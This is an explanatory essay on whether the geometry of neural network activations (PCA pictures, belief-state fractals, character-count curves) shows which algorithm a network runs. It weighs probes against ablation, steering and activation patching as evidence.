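# When does the geometry of a neural network's representations show which algorithm it runs?

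## What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The activations at any one place in a network form a vector, often with thousands of entries, which marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Different inputs give different points. The geometry of a network's representations is the arrangement of these points, meaning the distances and angles between them and any shape they form, such as a circle or a grid.

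Some of these shapes resemble what a familiar algorithm would produce. Suppose a network places the days of the week on a circle. A program could find the day five days after Thursday by moving five places around such a circle, and a researcher who sees the circle may conclude that the network does the same. That conclusion is an algorithmic reading, a claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, based on what its activations look like. Researchers disagree about when such readings are justified, and part of the disagreement is about what it means to run an algorithm.

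### Function, algorithm and physical parts

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to separate three questions about information-processing devices. The first is what function the device computes, and why. A cash register computes addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers. Addition suits the job because shoppers expect a bill to obey its rules (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods makes no difference). The second question is what algorithm the device uses to get from input to output. This includes a way to write numbers and a procedure for transforming them, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying when a column exceeds nine. The third is what physically carries out the procedure, which could be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil.

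The levels constrain each other only loosely. Many algorithms compute the same function, and the same algorithm can run on very different parts. Marr's example is a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the algorithmic level by arguing that systems with different components can produce the same result through the same pattern of organization, and that a description of the components alone would leave out that shared organization.

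Correct outputs therefore do not identify an algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a common motivation for looking inside networks. But Marr advised extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons. He put more trust in patterns of failure, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for human stereo vision largely because of perception experiments, while keeping the function in their theory the same.

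A neural network's parts are weights, multiplications and sums. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that networks blur the line between algorithm and parts. Someone could insist, for example, that the full list of matrix multiplications is the network's algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) grants that every network has an explanation of this sort, the trace of its computation on a given input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is far too long for anyone to learn much from it.

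One remedy is to require that an algorithm be short. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) defines a program P as admitting an f-succinct algorithm if P implements an algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f sets how much compression is required. We should not expect arbitrary settings of a large network's weights to meet a strict version of this standard. It is therefore a substantial claim that a network adds numbers by a named method. The claim means that a procedure short enough to write down describes what a great many weights do on that task, and that the network implements the procedure, meaning its internal steps causally mirror the procedure's steps.

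### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

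Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head assigns a weight A_ij to each position j that the current position i may look at, multiplies the stream x_j there by a matrix W_V, adds up the weighted results, and multiplies the sum by another matrix W_O:

head output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

This goes into the stream at position i, so after a few layers the vector above the word "bird" holds information about other words in the text as well as about birds. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the model's behavior would not change if the whole stream were rotated and every matrix that reads or writes it were rotated to match. The vector's individual entries therefore have no special significance. Rotation preserves distances and angles, which is one reason to study shapes rather than single entries.

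### How researchers make a PCA picture

Nobody can draw a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually reduce it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

A much-discussed picture of this kind comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a square grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, the string of words produced by a random walk over the grid. The model had to continue with a word that neighbors the last one. After enough text, the plotted points for the words also formed a grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a replication in ICLR Blogposts, used the same procedure with sixteen words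 and walks of 1,400 tokens. Each of the procedure's four steps discards some information.

The researcher first chooses a layer, here layer 26. This leaves out whatever the other layers hold, including any record of the order in which the model built up the shape. The geometry can differ a good deal between layers. When Park and colleagues arranged words on a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were near each other at layer 6 but almost opposite around layer 26.

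The researcher next averages the activations at every recent occurrence of a word, so that each word becomes one point. Park and colleagues averaged over a window of 50 tokens, and the replication over the last 200. Averaging erases every difference between occurrences of the same word. ICLR Blogposts plotted the 200 activations separately and found structure that the grid of sixteen averages doesn't show. The points for a single word split into clusters according to the word before it. For example, occurrences of "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for "plane".

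The researcher then centers the points by subtracting the mean of all sixteen averages from each one. This removes whatever the words have in common, along with the cloud's position relative to the origin.

Last, the researcher projects each centered point onto the top two components by taking its dot product with each. Sixteen centered points can span up to fifteen dimensions, so the drawing may leave out thirteen. PCA ranks directions by variance, which is a poor guide to importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify new inputs perfectly by two features, one simple and one complicated. Yet in its last layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%, and the top components showed clusters for the simple feature only. *Do Language Models Feel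 the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme imbalance in two small Qwen language models. In some layers, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance across emotionally neutral texts.

Park and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two principal components showed the days in their usual order. The scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth, even though the model did well on the scrambled task when given enough text.

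### Probes and interventions

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, whereas a linear probe tests for a quantity that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher freezes the network, records activations for many labeled inputs, and trains a linear readout to recover the label. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to tell positive adjectives from negative ones. Good accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear readout can recover the quantity, but a probe may also perform poorly when the quantity is present in another format. For example, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that the retina's signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it.

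PCA and probes analyze a network's activations without changing them. In an intervention, researchers change an activation partway through a run and measure the effect on the output. Let h be an activation vector and d a unit vector in the direction of, for example, a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two classes. The dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d.

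- **Ablation** removes that part: h becomes h − (h·d)d. The new vector has a dot product of zero with d. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the operation at every layer and token position, so that no later layer can put the direction back. Researchers also ablate whole components, replacing their output with zeros or with an average.
- **Steering** adds a chosen amount of the direction: h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength and may be negative. Khan and colleagues, for instance, set α to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of h.
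- **Activation patching** replaces h with the activation from a run on another input. Tigges and colleagues used pairs such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". They also patched along a single direction, leaving the rest of h as it was.

For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0). Ablating d gives (0, 4), and steering along d with α = 2 gives (5, 4). If the other run produced (−1, 7), patching the whole vector gives (−1, 7), and patching only along d gives (−1, 4).

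*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behavior. Copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the original activations are necessary for the behavior.

### Two programs that return 5050

We can use ordinary programs to see what these tools can establish, because we can check the results against the code. For example, two programs might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One loops through the numbers, adding each to a total that starts at zero. The other uses the formula n(n+1)/2, multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both return 5050, so they compute the same function using different algorithms.

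Now suppose an observer who cannot read the code inspects the memory of one of them and finds the number 1275, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 50. The loop reaches this total after fifty steps, and the formula does not require it. Finding the number is consistent with the loop, but a programmer could have written a formula program that also stores 1275, or all hundred partial sums, in a log that nothing reads. The number would then be an inert representation, which is information that an observer can decode from the system but that plays no causal part in the behavior under study.

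To find out, the observer overwrites 1275 with 1276 while the program runs. The loop then adds the numbers from 51 to 100, which total 3775, and returns 5051. The formula program with the log still returns 5050. An answer of 5051 therefore shows that the program uses the stored number.

This result does not yet show that the program loops. A program could instead use the formula to get 1275 for the numbers up to 50 and 3775 for the rest, then add the two. It would also return 5051 after the change. To distinguish the two programs, the observer would have to test other steps. The loop holds 465 after thirty additions, and changing that to 466 also produces 5051, but the program that adds the halves never holds 465.

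The example shows the difference between three claims, each stronger than the last. A quantity is *represented* if an observer can decode it from the system's internal state. It is *used* if the system's behavior depends on it. The strongest claim is that *the whole computation proceeds by the stated steps*. A program that runs the loop must use 1275, and a program that uses 1275 must represent it, but neither inference holds in reverse.

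Philosophers and interpretability researchers draw similar distinctions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats information and use as separate criteria for an internal variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds finer distinctions beyond use. An experiment may show that a component matters without showing which operation it performs, and knowing each component's operation still leaves open how the operations depend on one another. The difference between representing information and using it is familiar from neuroscience. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers can decode the category of a seen object across much of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize it.

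In Khan and colleagues' Qwen models, a probe using eight directions associated with emotions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. Removing those directions completely lowered each model's own accuracy on the task by more than nine percentage points. When the researchers scaled the removal down so that it disturbed the activations no more than removing random directions did, accuracy fell only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than it did with the random removal. The models were somewhat sensitive to these directions, but the probe's accuracy did not show how large the effect of removing them would be.

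### When evidence favors one algorithm over another

The observer in the example could have described every finding as "consistent with a loop". The table shows how little that phrase conveys.

| Observation | Loop | Formula | Formula with unread log | Formula on each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 5050 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1275 is in memory | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Changing 1275 to 1276 gives 5051 | yes | no such value | no | yes |
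| Changing 465 to 466 gives 5051 | yes | no such value | no | no such value |

Every row agrees with the loop. What distinguishes the rows is how many rivals they count against. The general rule, which statisticians call the law of likelihood, is that evidence E favors algorithm A over algorithm B only if E is more probable under A than under B. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

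The last factor is the odds before the evidence, and the factor in square brackets is what the evidence contributes. Both the loop and the formula are certain to output 5050, so that output contributes a factor of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The effect of finding 1275 depends on how many formula programs keep a log of partial sums. If one in ten does, finding 1275 multiplies the odds in favor of the loop by ten, but if nine in ten do, it multiplies them by only about 1.1.

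The same arithmetic applies to a grid or a circle in a network's activations. How strongly the shape supports one account depends on how often networks that work in some other way would show it too, which can't be learned from a picture of a single network. Researchers seldom have numbers to put into the formula, but they can work out the predictions of each rival account and look for a measurement on which those predictions differ. Hu and colleagues recommend this approach for interventions. They suggest stating which operation a component is supposed to perform, then working out where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

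## The case for reading an algorithm from geometry

Researchers who treat geometry as evidence of an algorithm look for shapes that a network running a different algorithm would be unlikely to produce. An intricate fractal that a theory specifies before anyone looks inside the network is much stronger evidence than a ring or a grid, which many processes produce.

### A fractal predicted in advance

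Shai, Marzen and colleagues made a prediction of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on strings from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

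An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters cannot be sure which state the process is in. The best such an observer can do is keep a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and revise it after every letter. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of three probabilities. Let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting letter x. The new belief is

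η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' theorem applied to one letter at a time. Starting from equal probabilities, the letter A gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The observer now favors the second state but still takes the first seriously.

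Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty. Each letter moves the points in the triangle by its own fixed rule. Because the same three rules apply repeatedly, the points an observer can reach form a fractal. The probabilities of the process determine the fractal's exact shape, so it can be calculated without any facts about transformers.

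Shai and colleagues then recorded the network's final residual stream vector a, which has 64 entries, for every possible input string. They computed the correct belief b for each string and fitted a linear map, b ≈ Wa + c. When they plotted the fitted beliefs, the fractal appeared in fine detail.

A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to fit any shape, so the team ran controls. They shuffled the beliefs among the strings, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection to the inputs. The regression then put every point near the center of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data and found a similar error on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

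Another possibility is that the network stores only its predictions for the next letter, which in Mess3 have much the same geometry as the beliefs. A second process makes it possible to distinguish the two. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer of this process can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. However, this geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, and not in any individual layer. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good predictions do not guarantee a linear representation of beliefs.

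*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) later compared two derived geometries. The experiment ran five hidden processes side by side and gave each combination of their outputs its own token. A network could track one joint belief about all five processes, which takes 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take 10 in total. Over training, the number of dimensions needed to hold 95% of the variance fell to about 10, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Larger networks behaved similarly, even though they had ample room for the joint belief. A comparison of likelihoods requires predictions from both accounts, and the researchers had worked out both.

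It is less clear how surprising the Mess3 fractal should be. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and recovered the correct beliefs with an R² as high as 0.925. But a probe did about as well on an untrained transformer, and a record of the last four symbols did as well or better. Recent symbols largely determine the belief, so almost anything that retains them will allow a rough reconstruction. The evidence in Mess3 therefore lies in the fractal's fine detail and in how that detail improves with training.

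In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) measured that improvement in sixteen Mess3 transformers. The error in the reconstructed beliefs fell along with the prediction error for most of ten million training steps. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the belief error eventually rose again and began to level off. One explanation is that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so the network settles on a shape close to the ideal fractal.

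### How the network builds the fractal

The observer computes each belief from the one before, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. This complicates the natural reading of the fractal, that the network revises its belief letter by letter as the observer does. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers work around this constraint.

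They found a second fractal, visibly different from the first, partway through the layer. It appears after attention has moved information between positions but before the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component that transforms the vector at each position separately. Its form closely matched a formula in which every letter makes its own correction to the starting belief π:

belief at position d = π + Σ_s (π T^{|z_s} T^{d−s} − π)

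T holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and T^{|z_s} holds the same probabilities given that the process emitted letter z_s. Each term of the sum is how much the letter at position s, taken alone, would shift the belief about the current state. In Mess3, the influence of a letter n places back shrinks as (1 − 3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With x = 0.15, the influence is 0.55 one place back, 0.30 two places back and 0.17 three places back.

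The attention weights shrank at this rate. Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed the decay before they settled on the formula, so the match was not an advance prediction. But the formula also implied the directions of the vectors that the head writes, and the vectors in the trained network pointed in those directions. It also implied that when x exceeds 1/3, the influence of past letters alternates between positive and negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be enough. Single-head networks did perform worse in this range, and with a second head the network converged on the predicted solution.

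The MLP then stretches and compresses the intermediate fractal into the Bayesian one. Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully characterize this step. Their formula also fits less well when the letters are very informative about the states, as they are in the 2024 experiment.

The final fractal is the one that letter-by-letter updating would produce, but the network reaches it by a parallel sum followed by a warp. Anyone who inferred the steps from the final shape would have been wrong. A different shape, earlier in the computation, revealed the difference. Geometry can distinguish between algorithms if researchers work out what shape each one should produce at its intermediate stages.

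The 2024 paper states that it did not test whether the network uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a causal test on the same trained network. They shifted activations within the plane found by ordinary regression, trying to set chosen beliefs, and compared the network's next-letter probabilities with those the beliefs imply. The output hardly changed, and the mean squared error was 0.214. They then used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and chose the penalty that gave the most accurate steering, which reduced the error to 0.002.

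The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal component, ordinary regression sets

weight = covariance with the target / variance of the activations

so a component along which activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ carried 91.5% of the ordinary regression's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues also trained a search to find the plane that best controls the output. The ridge plane lay 28.9° from it, and the ordinary regression's plane was almost perpendicular, at 89.8°. The network's output does depend on something close to the beliefs. But the ridge plane gives a visibly distorted fractal, with about forty times the reconstruction error, while the plane that draws the fractal best has almost no effect on the output.

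Ordinary language models are harder still to study, since nobody knows what hidden process generated their training text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) supplied a known process by training a model on readable text governed by eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A linear readout recovered the beliefs about those states, but its R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the same states without learning the order in which they occur. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief-like triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Only one of 13 promising candidates combined an advantage in prediction with a strong effect under steering.

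### From character counts to a line break

In natural text, researchers usually have no theory that predicts a fractal. They can still strengthen the case for a shape by finding the components that read it and checking in the weights what those components do to it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic language model.

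The study used text with lines of a fixed maximum width, as in old emails. To continue such text, the model has to predict when a line should end, so it needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of earlier lines, and the length of the next word. It has to work these out because tokens do not come labeled with their lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, so a single number gives the position along it even though it bends through several dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher relying on the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

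The curvature matters because attention depends on dot products. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix W_Q and the vector at an earlier position by a matrix W_K. The larger the dot product of the results, the more attention the earlier position receives. If the model stored the count c and the line width w as single numbers, the dot product would be proportional to c × w, which grows with either number and has no peak where the two are nearly equal. If the model instead represented them as unit vectors on a circle, at angles θ_c and θ_w, the dot product would be cos(θ_c − θ_w), which peaks when the angles match. Rotating one set of points by a fixed angle moves the peak to where the count is a few characters short of the width.

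The real curve has more dimensions than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that treat it this way. The weights of these "boundary heads" align each character count with a slightly larger line width, while those of a random head in the same layer do not. As a result, when the current line is almost full, a boundary head attends to the previous newline, where the model stores the line width.

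One such head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its output alone can't distinguish them. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted that there must be others, and they found several with different offsets. The sum of the heads' outputs forms a curve on which all the relevant distances to the end of the line are separated. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at separating the two, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

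Counting is spread over many heads. In the first layer, each important head writes along something close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together. Each head roughly estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens in the line by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

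The researchers also ablated the subspace that holds the count, which had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. In another experiment, they took a line of 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for its true count and added the average for a different count. Changing six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They got a similar result for the number of characters remaining.

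A further test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had moderate effects, but a few, mostly from code, had large ones. The size of the effect correlated with how much the string drew attention away from the newline. Marr trusted this kind of evidence, a characteristic failure that follows from one proposed mechanism and would follow from few others.

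### Steering along a curve

Another line of work changes a representation by moving it along the curve that the representations form. If the shape matters to the network, this should work better than moving it in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely resembled that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and held the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth, curved path. Varying the standard deviation instead produced a second path.

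Probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained to separate two neighboring means worked poorly on distant ones. No single direction represented "a higher mean" along the whole path.

To shift the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500, the standard method adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The output's mean reaches 500, but its spread becomes much too large because the straight line between the two averages leaves the bent path. When Sarfati and colleagues followed a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

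*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. It fitted one curve to the activations and another to the model's output probabilities. If the two curves match, points far apart on one should be far apart on the other. The table gives the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve.

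| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, but steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbors. They also worked backward from the output, searching for activations that would make it change naturally, and found paths that bend like the original curve. This is good evidence that the later layers are sensitive to the curve's shape.

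It is much weaker evidence of how the model calculates. The researchers fitted the activation curve at layer 28 of 32, averaging over all questions with the same answer, so that "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" contribute to one point. The curve therefore describes answers the model has largely worked out, and steering along it shows how the last few layers use them. A model that counts forward day by day and one that looks up each answer in a table could both end with the same ring.

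Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks, which operations then transform. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind both steering studies, argues that understanding a network requires knowing the structures and the operations. A data structure narrows down the possible algorithms, but it can leave more than one. For instance, a sorted list makes it possible to search by repeated halving, but a program can still read the list from beginning to end.

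### Looking before testing

Before researchers can intervene on a model's algorithm, they need to know which variables to target. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand how a model breaks lines by probing and patching, and report that "this turned out poorly". They did not know that they should distinguish the character count from the line width, or that the model stores the width only at newlines. They were also training probes for a single direction when the count lay on a curve. They made progress after using a second model to break the activations into millions of sparse features, which are directions that are only active a few at a time. Ten of these features responded to successive ranges of the character count, which suggested a curve. Even rigorous tests would have kept giving poor results if they had targeted the wrong variables.

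Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026, makes the strongest recent case for looking at individual neurons directly first. Many researchers believe that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, a hypothesis called superposition, and that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder must separate the concepts before anyone can study them. Cammarata argues that this belief rests largely on misread examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers.

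On his account, much of the apparent disorder comes from neurons that expand during training to detect related patterns. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An observer who saw the neuron only after training might think the patterns it detects are unrelated.

Goodfire, Cammarata's company, has published one objection to unit-by-unit reading. It describes a curve in a language model on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The 23 sparse features that make up the curve have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, and legal party names, but none is about rhyme. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the line-breaking setup on open models, also finds that automatic labels often miss what features do in counting. Gurnee and colleagues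 were confused by their own features until they tested them on synthetic text.

These examples concern sparse features, which Cammarata regards as the wrong place to start, so they do not directly refute his claims about neurons. Besides labeling, his method includes studying how neurons connect and running many experiments to test explanations. But his essay also describes a case in which direct inspection misled two experienced researchers, himself and Chris Olah. In 2019 they found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

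### What the line-breaking study leaves open

The line-breaking study is the most complete of these cases because it connects a shape to the heads that build it, the heads that read it and the resulting behavior. But Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into a single line width. It might use the longest length or keep a running average that favors recent lines. These two algorithms would give different answers in a document whose width changes partway through. They also did not study how the model handles uncertainty about its count, or next words that span several tokens.

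The causal evidence is also incomplete, because the interventions on the character count measured only whether the model broke the line. If the proposed algorithm is right, adding five to the count should reduce the model's internal estimate of the characters remaining by five, and affect the newline prediction only through that estimate. The prediction would change in that case, but it could also change if the count reached the output by an additional route.

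Giving a model the right sort of curve does not ensure that it can use it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on line breaking. Training its activations toward an idealized helix left an average error of 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the task left 4.6. The idealized helix may differ from the curve that models learn, and the heads that read the curve may also need training.

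## The case for requiring interventions

The line-breaking study was persuasive largely because its experiments changed the character count inside the model and thereby changed whether the line ended. Many interpretability researchers think such experiments should be required. They argue that a network may not use the information an observer can decode from it. On this view, researchers should claim that a network computes with a quantity only after changing that quantity and checking that the output changes to match.

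### What a probe leaves undecided

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a probe cannot distinguish between some networks that work differently. Suppose a linear probe predicts from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request. Later layers might use the same direction as the probe to produce the refusal, or they might use something else that varies with that direction. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases. On this evidence, Joshi and colleagues accept that refusal is decodable from the layer, but reject the claim that the layer computes refusal.

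A probe's accuracy on new inputs does not show whether it can be used to steer the model's output. In the Mess3 transformer, Emneby and colleagues found that ordinary regression predicted beliefs on held-out strings with about a tenth of the error of ridge regression, but only the ridge regression could steer the output.

Information that an early layer used can also remain in a transformer's residual stream long after the network has stopped using it, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing its contents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives this as one reason why a probe may detect information that the model never uses again.

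Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid, and found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer. The model cuts an image into squares, treats each square as a token, and gives its answer from an extra token called CLS. Huang and Chang took an image with two objects and a copy with only one, then patched the shared object's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered little about the total from object tokens there. In the last layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. The probe on the CLS token reached 90% by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final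 ones.

Someone who used probe accuracy to locate the counting would have chosen the layers where the object tokens no longer mattered. When Huang and Chang patched one object from a three-object image into a one-object image, the count rose to 2 but never reached 3. The patching showed that the token influenced the count, but not exactly what information it held.

Studies of other networks also found information that probes could decode but that had little effect on what the network did. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concludes that many features that help a probe tell truthful answers from deceptive ones have little causal effect on the behavior.

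### What ablation, patching and steering each add

Ablation tests whether a network needs a particular component or direction. If removing it ruins a behavior, the network depended on it for the tested inputs. A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a layer that stores a yes-or-no quantity y twice, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses the left-hand entry. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read y from the right-hand entry just as accurately. The network's accuracy will collapse if later layers read the left-hand entry and stay the same if they read the right-hand one. Either way, y is still in the layer, so the ablation cannot show whether the network needed y.

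Jiang found the same pattern in small trained networks. One task, parity, was to say whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd. On parity and a task about combining permutations, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the network lost between 78% and 98% of its accuracy above chance. It lost at most 4% when the same number of random directions were removed instead. The networks had therefore depended heavily on representations that seemed unused when only one direction was removed. Even this procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, so a copy of the information in another format could survive.

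Ablation can show that a network depends on a component, while patching can show what information the component carries. A patch replaces the component's activation with one from another input and tests whether the output follows that input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, a change in the output shows that the component carries information about that difference. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch establishes that a sufficient path exists, but other paths might pass the same test.

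Researchers who patch one component at a time can also miss interactions between components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider an attention head A that feeds a later head B. Let a and b be numbers that summarize their outputs, let a₀ be A's normal output on the prompt, and suppose that B responds to A according to b = ma + c. The model's output might then include the term

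λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

where λ sets the strength of the interaction. Patching A lets B recompute its output, which makes the right-hand bracket zero. Patching B leaves A at its normal value, which makes the left-hand bracket zero. Neither experiment can detect the term, however large λ is, but patching both heads together can.

Kadu and colleagues checked how much this matters for one connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that requires choosing the correct name from two. With B's output fixed, changing A altered B's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Researchers could therefore combine measurements of single heads quite safely there, but the result covers only one connection in one well-studied circuit.

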